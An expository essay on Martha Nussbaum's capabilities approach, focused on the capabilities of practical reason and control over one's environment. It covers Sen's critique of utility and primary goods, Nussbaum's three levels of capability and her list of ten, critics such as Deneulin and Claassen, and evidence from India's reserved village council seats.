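# Practical reason and control over one's environment in Nussbaum's list of central capabilities

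## Capabilities, functionings and the list of ten

The capabilities approach is a family of theories in political philosophy and development economics. Its adherents judge how well a person's life is going, and how just her society is, by what she is able to do and be, such as staying healthy, moving about, or taking part in politics. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in 1979, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it. She holds that a just society must secure ten "central capabilities" for every person, each to at least a minimum level.

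Two of the ten capabilities concern who makes the decisions. Practical reason is the ability to form a view of what a good life is and to plan one's life by it. Control over one's environment is the ability to take part in the political choices that govern one's life, and to hold property and work on equal terms with others. A person can have one without the other. A dissident in prison may have thought hard about how to live and yet control almost nothing, while a voter with a house and a job may never have had the schooling or leisure to ask what she wants from life. Nussbaum gives practical reason, but not control, an organizing role among the ten. This difference affects which decisions a person can hand over to someone else, or to a machine, without losing something she is owed as a matter of justice.

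### Equality of what?

Equality of one thing tends to bring inequality of another. People with equal incomes will not be equally happy, and making them equally happy would require unequal incomes. In *Equality of What?*, a lecture at Stanford, Sen (1979) considered three answers to the title's question and rejected all three, mostly by testing them against the case of a disabled man who gets less out of a given income than other people do.

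Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of satisfaction, or "utility". If a fixed amount of income is to be divided, and each extra unit does a person a little less good than the one before, the sum is largest when the last unit does everyone the same amount of good. This equalises what economists call marginal utility, but it treats the disabled man badly. Suppose that he gets half as much utility as his neighbour from any given income. If, for example, the neighbour's utility is twice the square root of his income, the disabled man's is just the square root of his, and they have 100 units to share, the sum peaks when the neighbour has 80 and the disabled man 20. The disabled man would have been worse off than his neighbour even with an equal split, and the utilitarian division widens the gap. Sen notes that this need not happen to every disadvantaged person, since someone with low total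 utility may still gain a lot from one more unit. It happens to people whose total and marginal utility are both lower than other people's at the same income.

One could instead equalize total utility or, failing that, favour whoever has the least of it. The disabled man would then get extra income. But this rule ignores how much others lose. It ranks the pair of utilities (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), though the better-off person gives up one unit in the first case and seven in the second. It also ignores how many people lose, and puts one worst-off person ahead of a million others. A deeper problem is that the man's utility may be as high as anyone's if he is cheerful by temperament or has learned to expect little. He then has no claim to help, though he still cannot get about.

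The third answer came from John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", the things any rational person would want whatever her plans: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure the disabled man has the same goods as others, so he gets nothing extra. Sen saw a kind of fetishism in this, because Rawls treated the goods themselves as the advantage, when what matters is what they do for people, which varies from person to person. Rawls had already argued that hard cases distract our moral perception by arousing pity for people distant from us. Sen replied that leaving such cases out may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that needs also vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the problem extends well beyond a few hard cases. Sen (1987)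 later conceded in *Freedom of Choice* that primary goods might still serve for choosing fair social arrangements, which was Rawls's purpose, even if they are a poor measure of how free each person is.

Only the man's inability to move about remains. If we think that society owes him help even though he is contented, has his share of goods and would be expensive to help, the reason must lie in what he can and cannot do. Sen called such elementary abilities "basic capabilities", and gave as further examples meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and joining in the life of the community. The argument works by elimination and will convince only those who agree that the contented man still has a claim, which a thoroughgoing utilitarian can deny. Sen also kept his proposal separate from his criticism, so a reader could agree that all three measures fail and look for another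 replacement.

Nussbaum agrees that the contented man has a claim, and she argues the point most strongly about women. In this literature, a preference that has shrunk to fit bad circumstances is called an adaptive preference. *Nature, Function, and Capability* (Nussbaum 1988) draws on Sen's work for a stark example: women in many parts of the world who say they are doing well while suffering from diseases of malnutrition. She does correct Sen on disability. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum 2003) points out that wheelchair users, who finish first in marathons, have trouble getting around for thoroughly social reasons, such as missing ramps and buses without lifts.

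The choice of measure also changes how whole countries compare. In the 1984 figures that Sen used, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years. Sri Lanka had $360 per head and a life expectancy of 70, and China had $310 and 69. Strictly, life expectancy measures how long people live, not how long they are able to live. Sen uses the first as a proxy for the second because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to.

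### What people can do and what they do

The substitution fails for most things other than survival, so the approach needs two terms. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as voting or being nourished; Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls these "doings" and "beings". A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it.

Hunger is the standard example of the difference between functionings and capabilities. A woman who fasts for her religion and a woman who starves in a famine may be alike in their functioning, since neither is eating and both are losing weight. But the first could choose to eat and the second could not. *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, an article on Sen in the Indian magazine Frontline, gives the example of a poet who goes hungry. Whether or not hunger improves his poetry, he is living as a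 free human being if he chose it, but not if society forced it on him.

Sen defines a person's capability as the set of all combinations of functionings open to her, and the life she leads is one member of that set. The fasting woman's set includes both eating and not eating, while the starving woman's includes only not eating. Standard economic theory values a set of options by the one a person chooses, so it would count the person as equally well off if all the others disappeared. On that view, she would lose nothing if a guardian always chose for her what she would have chosen herself. Sen objects that economists have mostly assumed this without asking whether having a choice is valuable in itself.

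Nussbaum concludes that governments should aim at capability and let each person decide whether to function in that way. Her example is the American Amish, who believe that it is wrong to take part in political life. They would feel violated by a law that made them vote, yet they endorse the right of citizens to vote. Nussbaum finds the same idea in Aristotle, who defined a citizen as someone authorized to share in judging and deliberating. In Athenian terms, the citizen's name is in the lottery for office, and he can decline if it is drawn.

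None of this settles which functionings matter. One can divide up a person's doings and beings without end, so choosing the ones that count is, as Sen says, already a value judgment. Sen thinks some comparisons need no further judgment. If people agree on which functionings count but not on how much each one counts, they can still say that a person who does at least as well as another on every functioning, and better on at least one, has the higher standard of living. If she is better nourished but worse housed, the two cannot be ranked until someone narrows down the weights, and Sen is content to leave some comparisons open. He has also declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities, on grounds of democratic deliberation. Nussbaum thinks that without a list the approach gives too little guidance about justice.

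### Three levels of capability

Nussbaum distinguished three senses of "capability" in 1988, while working out what Aristotle thought a city should distribute to its people. One of Aristotle's examples, playing the flute, can illustrate all three.

A child who has never touched an instrument has what Nussbaum calls a B-capability (B for basic) to play if she has the natural makeup to do so, given lessons, time and whatever else learning requires. (Sen's "basic capabilities" of 1979 are different, being elementary abilities like getting about.) After ten years of lessons, she has an I-capability (I for internal), a trait that lets her choose to play as soon as suitable circumstances arise. She may still be unable to play, because she has pawned her flute or because the law forbids women to perform. She has an E-capability (E for external conditions) when she has the internal ability and no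 circumstances impede or prevent its exercise. Nussbaum later calls the three basic, internal and combined capabilities. "Combined" is the better word for the third because it includes the second.

Nussbaum deliberately worded the definition of the third level negatively, because ordinary life does not offer every opportunity at every moment. A person of some means, for example, remains capable of generosity even when nobody is around to receive it.

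A government has a different job at each step. Schooling takes a child from the basic level to the internal one. Moving from the internal level to the combined one requires money, time and laws that allow the activity. Aristotle's example was the common meals, an essential part of social life in some Greek cities. Sparta made citizens pay for their own meals and took political rights away from those who could not, whereas Crete supplied the meals from public harvests and herds. Nussbaum adds that the internal and combined levels are not sharply separate, because conditions that keep an adult from exercising an ability will weaken it if they last.

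The basic level determines who has a claim, and Aristotle used it to exclude people. He held that "natural slaves" lacked the natural capacity to deliberate and that women had it only in a deficient form. Nussbaum rejects this application as unjust but keeps the principle that undeveloped human abilities have a claim to development. On her reading of Aristotle, a city should not spend resources on people who cannot use them at all, so someone with a profound mental disability might still have no claim to help in planning a life. In her own later theory, society owes the central capabilities to every person.

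### The ten, and what they are for

In the 2003 version, which Nussbaum calls open-ended, the ten run as follows, much shortened:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of a decent education and under freedom of expression.
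5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling "justified anger", without fear stunting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of the good and planning one's life in its light.
7. Affiliation: living with and for others, and having a standing equal to theirs.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: effective political participation, and property and work on equal terms.

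The ten capabilities are separate, and more of one cannot make up for a lack of another, but they support one another. In the lecture *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum cites research by the economist Bina Agarwal, who found that women with land rights can stand up to domestic violence much better than landless women. Nussbaum also singles out practical reason and affiliation as the two that "organize and suffuse" the rest.

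Nussbaum grounds the list in human dignity. She begins with an intuitive idea of a life worthy of a human being, borrows the phrase "truly human functioning" from the young Marx, and asks what must be available in such a life. In the lecture she explains that we feel something has gone to waste when circumstances blight a human being's powers of action and expression, but not when a turtle lives a merely animal life. She takes this feeling to show that human abilities have a moral claim to development. The argument may establish that some abilities matter enormously, but it does not show that the list should have ten items or that play belongs on it next to bodily health. Nussbaum allows for such disputes, saying that someone who would strike out an item disagrees with her about the contents of the list, not about the project of defining minimal justice by one.

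In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum (2000) wants the list to underpin constitutional principles that all governments should respect and implement. The list is a partial theory of justice. A society that leaves people below the threshold on any of the ten capabilities is not fully just, however rich it is, but she does not claim that a society above the threshold on all ten is fully just. The list also requires governments to do more than refrain from interfering. Nussbaum contrasts the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which restricts what Congress may do, with the Indian Constitution, which typically states rights affirmatively, as things that citizens shall have. She prefers the Indian wording because capabilities need material and institutional support.

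Nussbaum words the items abstractly so that each society's citizens, legislatures and courts can specify them in more detail. A rule on free speech that suits Germany, with its history, might be too restrictive for the United States. She offers the list for political purposes only and does not base it on any particular metaphysics, because she hopes people of different religions and philosophies can each endorse it for their own reasons. She also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She thinks it applies to every country, but she would allow military or economic sanctions only in grave cases involving recognized crimes against humanity.

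The list took more than a decade to reach this form. In 1988 Nussbaum had the three levels but not yet the ten items, although she already put the capability of choosing at the centre of every area of life. Her 1990 essay on Aristotelian social democracy included a list, with practical reason in nearly its present wording but without control over one's environment. Its last item was being able to live one's own life and nobody else's, in one's own surroundings. By 2000 control, with its political and material halves, had taken the last place. *Women and Human Development* defended the approach mainly against utilitarianism, and *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) defended it against Rawls and the social contract tradition. Nussbaum's 2011 book, also called *Creating Capabilities*, introduced the approach to general readers. Her wording of practical reason and of control is the same in the 2003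 article and in the lecture.

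## Practical reason and how it organizes the other capabilities

Practical reason is the sixth capability on Nussbaum's list. She defines it as being able to "form a conception of the good" and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life. She adds that this entails protection for liberty of conscience and religious observance.

A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worth living. It need not be a philosophy, or original. A woman who thinks she should bring up her children in her faith and leave the farm in better order than she found it has a conception of the good, even if she never puts it into words and millions of people share her religion. But she must be able to form it, which is hard for anyone whose family and teachers have hidden every alternative.

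In 1988 Nussbaum observed that people's values, like their preferences, can adapt to bad circumstances, since those who have never known an alternative can often do little more than endorse the way things are. Critical reflection guards against this danger by letting a person ask whether her plans serve the things she cares about and whether those things deserve her care.

The reflection is about planning one's life, which is more than choosing between options as they come up. A man in an institution might pick his lunch, his shirt and his television programme every day, while the staff decide where he lives, whom he sees and how he spends his time. Despite his daily choices, he has almost no part in planning his life.

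Practical reason requires legal protection for liberty of conscience. A person who has thought hard about religion and reached a firm view has the internal capability, but if the state punishes heresy, she lacks the combined capability because she cannot safely live by her conclusions.

The fourth capability, senses, imagination and thought, is closely related to the sixth, practical reason. The fourth covers literacy, basic mathematics and science, the enjoyment and making of works of one's own choice, and freedom of expression. Roughly, it concerns using one's mind on any subject, while the sixth concerns using it to decide how to live. A gifted mathematician whose father decides where she works and whom she marries has much of the fourth and little of the sixth. Religion falls under both, because worship is an activity of the mind and senses and also part of a person's answer to how she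 should live. In the earlier *Capabilities and Human Rights*, Nussbaum (1997) linked the two more closely by describing the fourth as the general capability to use one's mind and senses in a way directed by one's own practical reason.

Nussbaum calls practical reason and affiliation "architectonic", from the Greek for a master builder. In her 2011 book, she says that these two capabilities "organize and pervade" the others on her list. She does not give control over one's environment this role. Practical reason organizes the other capabilities because planning a life means choosing and ordering the functionings that go with them, for example by deciding how much of the week to give to work, worship or play. It pervades them because people who have the other capabilities in a form that suits human dignity also have a say in how they use them.

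Affiliation pervades the other capabilities in much the same way. A government that creates jobs without thinking about relations in the workplace has not done enough, and neither has a health service that ignores patients' need for privacy with those they love. Nussbaum also calls the organizing roles of practical reason and affiliation similar, but this parallel is weaker. Practical reason organizes a person's own activities, while affiliation, as she explains it, organizes public deliberation, since people settle policy together as relatives, friends, members of groups and citizens.

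### The argument from Aristotle and Marx

The idea began as an interpretation of Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that we must say what an activity is before we can say what it is to do it well. A treatise on playing the aulos, a Greek reed pipe, has to begin with what the aulos is and how it differs from other instruments. Similarly, we need to know what makes a life human before we can say what a good human life is. A life of only nutrition and growth is not a human life, because plants also have it, and Aristotle says that a sleeper lives the life of a plant. A life organized around sense perception would be an animal's. This leaves a life organized by practical reasoning as the human one.

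On the reading of Aristotle that Nussbaum defends, eating and perceiving are human activities when reason organizes the life they belong to and also infuses each of them. Eating in a human way means aiming at the proper use and enjoyment of food. Gobbling it like a wild animal provides nourishment but does not meet this standard.

Karl Marx supplied the idea that circumstances can take this human form away. In his manuscripts of 1844 he described a worker who has no choice or control over his activity. The worker still eats, drinks and has children, but in doing so he "no longer feels himself to be anything but an animal". Marx added that for someone who is starving, food does not exist in its human form, and his eating would be hard to tell from an animal's. Marx was reading Aristotle's *Politics* closely in those years, and Nussbaum thinks he took from it both the contrast between human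 and merely animal functioning and the claim that people need material and social conditions to function in the human way.

In 1988 practical reason was the only thing that Nussbaum said all human functionings have in common. Affiliation later joined it, also with support from Aristotle, who thought that nobody would choose to live without friends even if he had every other good. The full argument can be set out in five steps:

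1. A just society owes each person a life worthy of human dignity, which is more than survival or contentment.
2. Some ways of eating, working or moving about fall short of that standard even though the activity itself goes on.
3. What they lack is the person's own planning, or other people's treatment of her as a social being of equal worth.
4. Each of the other capabilities therefore takes its dignified form only together with practical reason and affiliation.
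5. A policy in any area, from food to employment, must respect both.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Someone who cares only about pleasure could reply that the worker's meals lack only good food and time to enjoy it. Aristotle accused this kind of opponent of "choosing the life of dumb grazing animals". Nussbaum draws attention to the word "choosing". The hedonist weighs up ways of living and picks one, so he relies on reason to run his own life even as he argues for a life without it. She admits that this does not refute him, since he can still prefer the mindless life if he gives up convictions about who he is that most people hold very firmly.

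A harder objection to the third step is that other items on the list also seem to belong in any fully human activity. Eating without ever feeling pleasure or gratitude seems defective too, as does work in which nobody may laugh, yet Nussbaum does not call emotions or play architectonic. She writes cautiously that two capabilities "appear" to play the role. The argument gives good reason to count practical reason and affiliation as architectonic, but less reason to exclude the others.

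### A patient who eats well

Nussbaum holds that people who are well nourished but have no power to plan their own health and nutrition are receiving the kind of care we give to infants. Suppose a woman spends three months on a hospital ward after a fall. A dietitian plans her meals, the kitchen sends them up at set times, and she regains the weight she had lost. She would count as a success in a survey of nutrition, but nobody has asked her what she likes, when she gets hungry, or whether she would prefer to eat with the woman in the next bed.

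A patient who may send back her meal tray can choose not to eat, like the woman who fasts for her religion. By that test she has the capability to be nourished as well as the functioning. But she has no part in planning her meals, and practical reason requires that she can help to plan them, not only accept or reject someone else's plan. Nussbaum says that respect for practical reason is "just another way of alluding to the centrality of choice", which understates her point, because a person can choose at every meal without having any influence on the options.

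If the dietitian explains what the patient's bones need and asks about her habits, they may settle on the same food at the same hours as before. The two regimes would be identical as functionings, but only the second would respect her practical reason. The argument is no objection to a nurse feeding an unconscious patient through a tube, since the patient cannot be consulted until she wakes.

For Nussbaum, affiliation adds a separate requirement that those who provide the food treat the patient as an equal and as a person with relationships. The ward could let the patient plan every menu and still fail this requirement by forbidding visitors at mealtimes, so that she has to eat alone. Someone who prefers to eat alone loses nothing by doing so.

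Moving about works in the same way. A woman whose brother drives her wherever he thinks she should go travels as far as other people, but she does not decide where. Nussbaum wrote both architectonic capabilities into the tenth item on the list, which includes work in which people exercise practical reason and recognize one another as equals.

The argument also applies to whole populations. In 1988 Nussbaum wrote that lawgivers should not hand out food and let people "graze", but should make it possible for them to regulate their nutrition by their own reason. She suggested that this might count in favour of famine relief in cash or through paid work, because people can then fit food into their own plans, whereas a direct grant of food treats them more like plants. The argument has limits, because cash buys nothing where the markets are empty, and a starving person needs food before she needs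 a choice of what to eat.

### Three readings of "organize and pervade"

Nussbaum claims that practical reason is present in the other capabilities when they take a form that suits human dignity. This sets a standard for what counts as dignified. It would be false as a description of every functioning, since people digest and sleep without planning to, and, as Marx pointed out, a worker can eat without exercising choice. The standard requires that people be able to plan, whether or not they do. Nussbaum describes people as lacking dignity in their circumstances when nobody has empowered them to exercise practical reason, and someone who could plan her meals but eats whatever is in the cupboard has that power.

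The claim might instead mean that the other capabilities have their full worth only with practical reason, so that people without it receive something valuable in a form that falls short of what a just society owes them. A stronger version of this reading, that the other functionings are worth nothing without practical reason, is harder to defend, though some of Nussbaum's earlier writing comes close to it. In 1988 she said that a life without practical reason as its guiding element is "less than human" and so has no chance of being good human functioning. But that judgment was about a whole life, and it does not follow that each meal in such a life has no value. In 2011 she said more mildly that the situation of people who are nourished but have no say is "not fully" in keeping with human dignity. Food that keeps the hospital patient alive does her a great deal of good, and Nussbaum nowhere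 suggests otherwise.

Nussbaum's theory rules out a third possibility, that practical reason and affiliation take priority whenever capabilities conflict. Under such a rule, a hospital short of money would have to cut its patients' food before it cut the dietitian's time for consulting them. Since no capability can stand in for another, a government that cannot bring people up to the threshold on two capabilities at once faces what Nussbaum calls a tragic choice, in which every option wrongs somebody. One option may still be clearly worse than another. In a play by Aeschylus, Eteocles must kill his brother or see his whole city destroyed, and Nussbaum thinks the destruction of the city is plainly worse, though killing a brother remains a horrible wrong. But she does not say that the option that protects practical reason is always better.

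Nussbaum does let some capabilities take priority for a time, but on grounds other than their architectonic role. The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to promote others, and Nussbaum accepts this as a reason for a government to spend scarce money on one thing first. Affiliation is one of their examples, and she adds access to credit, which helped an Indian woman named Vasanti to stay away from an abusive husband and earn a living. Which capabilities are fertile depends on the circumstances, whereas practical reason and affiliation are architectonic everywhere. Nussbaum would not need fertility as a separate test if the architectonic role already settled which capability comes first.

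So the second reading, in its milder form, fits her texts best, and it includes what is true in the first. The verb "organize" still implies a kind of priority, but the person sets it. She may rank her functionings by her own idea of the good, for example by giving up her evenings of music to run for the town council or neglecting her health to finish a novel. A government may not give her less health in exchange for more music.

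These readings also suggest why control over one's environment has no architectonic role. Practical reason and affiliation are supposed to be part of what eating, working or learning consists in when people do it with dignity. Political power and property affect everything else on the list, which makes control fertile, but they are not part of the other capabilities in this way. Voters decide how much money hospitals receive, for example, and landless women find it harder to resist violence at home. A foreign resident who has no vote can still plan her meals, friendships and worship, and these can be fully human activities even though the lack of a vote may be an injustice. Nussbaum does not spell out this reason, and the distinction is hard to draw because nobody can plan much of a life without some power over her surroundings. Marx complained that the worker lacked both choice and control,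 which Nussbaum's list separates by placing planning under the sixth item and power over the workplace under the tenth.

### Autonomy and rationality

Since the mid-1990s Nussbaum has described herself as a political liberal, someone who thinks the state should rest on principles acceptable to people with different ideas of the good life, including those who do not prize autonomy. Many of her critics doubt that the description fits. People who prize autonomy think a life is better if the person has examined and chosen it for herself, and Nussbaum's central example of what dignity requires seems to assume this. A devout man who believes that questioning his elders is a sin may think critical reflection harmful. If practical reason has to pervade every part of a dignified life, a state based on Nussbaum's list appears to side against him.

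The usual reply is that the state secures only the capability. It ensures that the devout man could reflect on his life and change it, but leaves him free to obey his elders instead. Nussbaum explicitly allows for a life under authority if the person has chosen it. The architectonic claim can be read the same way. When she says that a situation falls short of human dignity, she is criticizing a hospital that never consults its patients, not a patient who prefers to let the dietitian choose the meals.

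This works well for adults and less well for children. Nussbaum thinks it right to require some functionings of children, as compulsory schooling does, because they could not otherwise have the capabilities as adults. But a school that trains children in critical reflection will make some of them unable to live as unquestioningly as their parents do. Nussbaum raised this difficulty in 1988, when she asked whether a public education based on a substantial account of the good imposes something that makes many later choices impossible. At the least, her theory requires the state to value people's ability to choose how to live above some parents' wish that their children never face the question. This commitment is weaker than the full ideal of autonomy, but some citizens will still reject it.

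Others worry that the theory ranks people by how well they reason. Aristotle excluded slaves and women on this ground. The Stoics regarded both as having equal worth, but because they saw reason in every human being as a share of the divine. Both views leave a person with little capacity for reasoning in a weak position.

Nussbaum breaks with both. She treats reasoning as one of the things that a certain kind of animal does, rather than contrasting it with our animal nature. She holds that every child of human parents who is capable of some active striving has equal dignity, whatever their intelligence, and that people who need more help to reach the threshold should get more. People keep their dignity even when society prevents them from planning their lives, and she compares it then to a promissory note that nobody has honoured. She thus corrects her language of 1988, when she could still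 call a life without practical reason "less than human", and blames the conditions in which people live.

Affiliation also helps with this objection, because it means reasoning is not the only ability that matters in every area of life. *Human Capabilities and Human Authorities* (2003), a comment on *Women and Human Development*, lists loving others and doing dignified work, along with rational thought, among the abilities that Nussbaum thinks make a life fully human. The objection still has some force for someone who will never be able to plan, since the architectonic claim seems to imply that no part of her life can take its fully dignified form. Nussbaum answers that a guardian may exercise some capabilities on such a person's behalf.

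### The common good

The development scholar Séverine Deneulin objects from the opposite side that Nussbaum made practical reason too liberal when she moved away from Aristotle. *Recovering Nussbaum's Aristotelian Roots* (Deneulin 2011) argues that human reasoning, as Nussbaum once described it, has three parts: perceiving what a particular situation calls for, knowing what one is pursuing, and deliberating so that means and ends adjust to each other. What one pursues includes the good of the relationships one belongs to. On this view, affiliation is a fact about human life, and people can choose how they relate to others but not whether they do.

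Deneulin illustrates this with a woman in Britain who has 28 days of holiday. She can fly to a luxury hotel with a golf course, rent a hut without electricity in the countryside, or go on working. The flight may do her relationship good, but it adds to carbon emissions, and the golf course may use water that local farmers need. The hut does the relationship as much good with less harm to others, and working through the holiday helps sustain a culture that harms families. Deneulin thinks a political liberal can say only that the choice is the woman's own. On the Aristotelian view, the options differ in how well they serve the common good, and the woman reasons well only if she takes that into account.

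Deneulin presses the point because of cases like that of Wildo, a farmer in the Bolivian highlands who breeds alpacas on his ancestors' land. Climate change has reduced the snow that waters his pastures, his animals are dying, and he may have to choose between malnutrition and a life in the city that he does not value. Deneulin argues that no list of entitlements will save his way of life if people elsewhere are free to pursue any conception of the good, including one that causes high carbon emissions. In the later version of the paper, Deneulin (2013) makes climate change the main reason for returning the capabilities approach to its Aristotelian roots.

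The case against liberalism is weaker than it looks. Deneulin says that liberalism treats a freely chosen life as itself the human good, but a political liberal takes no position on what the human good is. Nussbaum can also defend Wildo without judging how other people spend their holidays. Malnutrition puts him below the threshold, and a government may limit emissions for that reason, just as it may stop a factory from poisoning a river without holding that factory owners live badly. Nussbaum had her own reason for leaving Aristotle behind on this point. She recalled in 1997 that she had called his theory "grossly defective" from the start because it gave people no rights against government interference in certain areas of choice. People would badly need such rights in a state that took the common good as the standard for reasoning well.

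Deneulin does show that rights and laws depend on citizens' motivation. Free speech, in her example, depends on citizens who see one another in a certain way and act accordingly, which no constitution can bring about by itself. Limits on emissions likewise depend on voters being willing to accept them. Nussbaum's definition of affiliation covers part of this, since it includes showing concern for other people and imagining their situation. But as a political liberal, she can only ensure that citizens are able to show such concern. If enough of them choose not to, the entitlements on her list will lack defenders.

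### Agency as the foundation

Alan Gewirth, Nussbaum's colleague at the University of Chicago, based his moral theory on the ability to act. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he reasoned from the standpoint of an agent, meaning anyone who acts for a purpose. An agent must regard her purpose as good, at least for her, and so must regard the means to it as good. Freedom and a basic level of well-being are means to every purpose, since people can achieve very little if they are dead or captive. She must therefore want other people not to interfere with her freedom or well-being, and must claim a right to both. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent, so she would contradict herself if she denied the same right to any other agent.

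Philosophers have disputed every step of Gewirth's argument, and the most vulnerable is the move from wanting something to having a right to it. Even if I must want you not to interfere with me, whatever my plans are, Gewirth still has to show that my wanting this gives you a reason to comply. If his argument works, it achieves more than Nussbaum's. She shows the hedonist what he would lose by rejecting practical reason, while Gewirth tries to show that nobody who acts can reject the rights of agents. Nussbaum finds such arguments interesting and thinks they can persuade some opponents, but she does not rely on them.

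The philosophers Rutger Claassen and Marcus Düwell think that Nussbaum should give practical reason priority over the other capabilities. They imagine a "Humorless Warrior", a very serious and aggressive man whom anyone would recognize as human. Nussbaum's list protects laughter, which he does not want, but leaves out fighting, which is just as human an ability. They argue that an appeal to what is human cannot explain this difference, so the list needs a better test. They suggest taking practical reason off the list and using it to select the other items. A capability would qualify if people need it to be agents. When capabilities conflict, the one more necessary for agency would come first, so life would take precedence over play. Nussbaum's refusal of trade-offs rules out giving practical reason this priority.

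Their Warrior example is a weaker objection to Nussbaum's later work, in which she says explicitly that the list rests on an ethical judgment about which human abilities are valuable, and that this judgment excludes cruelty. She still has to explain why it includes laughter. The proposed test would settle that question, but the list would lose a great deal, probably including humour, sexual satisfaction and a relation to other species. Affiliation would also lose its special role, because in Gewirth's theory a person's relations with others play no part in deriving her rights. The hospital patient could then complain that nobody consulted her, but she could complain about always eating alone only if it made her less able to act.

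Claassen has since built his own theory on this foundation. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* describes how he reorganizes the approach around one central capability, "navigational agency", partly to stop the list from growing indefinitely. He calls his position moderately perfectionist, meaning that the state may promote a particular view of the good life within limits, so he openly accepts something close to the ideal that critics accuse Nussbaum of concealing. On a theory of this kind, a vote or a piece of land would be a matter of justice only so far as people need it to act on their own purposes, whereas Nussbaum lists political and material control in its own right.

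## Control over one's political and material environment

The tenth capability on Nussbaum's list has a political part and a material part. "Environment" here means a person's surroundings, including institutions and material things; nature comes under the eighth capability. The political part is being able to participate effectively in the "political choices that govern one's life", with a right of participation and protection for free speech and association. The material part covers holding property, both land and movable goods, with the same property rights as others. It also covers seeking employment on equal terms, freedom from unwarranted search and seizure, and "being able to work as a human being".

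Some phrases in Nussbaum's entry for this capability describe what a person is able to do, and others describe rights she has. Nussbaum mixes the two on purpose, using the language of rights to remind people that they may choose whether to act. But she puts effective participation ahead of the right to participate, since a person can have the right and be unable to use it.

### Rights on paper

In many countries, some women have a legal right to vote but risk violence if they leave the house. A woman in this position may follow the campaign, be able to read the ballot and know which candidate she prefers, so she has the internal capability to vote. But she stays at home on polling day because her husband has threatened to beat her. Nussbaum says such women have a nominal right of political participation without the capability. On her view, a government has secured a right only when people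 can do what that right entitles them to do.

The woman still has a right in some sense. Nussbaum accepts that people can have a justified claim before any law recognizes it, and that officials can ignore a claim the law does recognize. The woman has a claim to take part in politics, and her constitution acknowledges it, but her government has not met it.

Nobody from the government is stopping her, however. If a right only protects against interference by the state, hers is intact. This is one reason Nussbaum prefers the affirmative wording of the Indian Constitution, which lawyers have usually understood to cover private obstacles as well. The American wording leaves it unclear whether private people or the market can violate a citizen's fundamental rights. Nussbaum blames the neglect of private obstacles on the old division between a public sphere, which the state regulates, and a private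 sphere, which it leaves alone. The two spheres are not separate in this case, because a threat made at home keeps a citizen out of public life.

Nussbaum's standard gives governments a large task whose limits are hard to define. The police can act on a threat of violence, but not when a husband sulks for a week whenever his wife goes to a meeting, or when a woman comes home from paid work to all the cooking and cleaning and has no evening left for politics. Both women participate less effectively than they otherwise would. Nussbaum's wording does not specify how much help the state owes them, which depends on where a society sets the threshold.

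### Solon's reform and the single vote

Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens in the early sixth century BC, gave the common people the power to elect their magistrates and call them to account. Aristotle described this as the "most necessary capability" (the Greek word, *dunamis*, also means power) and said that without it the people would have lived the life of slaves. Nussbaum cites the passage to show how important Aristotle thought it was for people to be able to take part in politics.

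The comparison with slaves is about control over whoever makes the decisions. A slave with a kind master may eat better than a free labourer, but he has no such control. Elections give people some control before decisions are made, and calling officials to account gives them some afterwards. Solon's reform was modest, since he kept the offices for the wealthier classes. Nussbaum asks for more, and whether justice requires equal political rights or only sufficient ones is a question about the threshold.

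Solon gave power to the people as a body, in which each citizen had one vote among many. A sceptic can reply that one vote gives a person almost no control over anything. A vote decides a two-way election only if everyone else's votes are tied. If a million other people each voted by tossing a coin, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 1,250. If each of them instead had a 51% chance of voting for the same candidate, the chance of a tie would be negligible. In practice nobody knows this percentage in advance. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 100,000 with a million other voters, and about 1 in 100 in a village with a thousand other voters.

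A citizen of a large country can vote all her life without ever deciding an election. If control means being able to bring about an outcome, she has far less control over her government than over what she eats, and she would lose almost no control if the state took away her vote.

One citizen among millions has little influence over political decisions, so "control" is a rather grand name for what Nussbaum describes. But she defines it as being able to participate effectively in political choices, which millions of people can do at once even though they cannot all be decisive. Anyone who had much more influence than the rest would to that extent be ruling them, so equal control over a common decision in a large country means a small share for each person.

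The arithmetic also leaves out the effect of a whole group losing the vote. Politicians could ignore women if none of them could vote, even though taking the vote from one woman would hardly ever change a result. Each woman's benefit from the right therefore depends largely on other women having it too. This is also why free speech and association, which let people form groups that politicians have to notice, belong in the political part of the tenth capability.

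In the early 1990s, a constitutional amendment in India reserved a third of village council seats, and a third of the posts of council head, for women. This created something close to an experiment on whether a group's share of power changes what governments do. Nussbaum says the capabilities approach strongly suggests such measures, because under it governments should ask from the start what keeps people from participating fully and then remove it. The right to stand for election does not help women much if families and parties put forward only men.

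Officials allotted the reserved headships at random, so the economists Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo could compare councils that had to elect a woman as head with councils that otherwise differed only by chance. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), they studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan and used villagers' requests and complaints to the councils to find out what men and women wanted. Women in both states raised drinking water more often than men did, and councils with a reserved headship invested more in it. Roads provide a better test, because women asked for them more often than men in West Bengal and less often in Rajasthan. Councils with a reserved headship did more for roads than other councils in West Bengal and less in Rajasthan.

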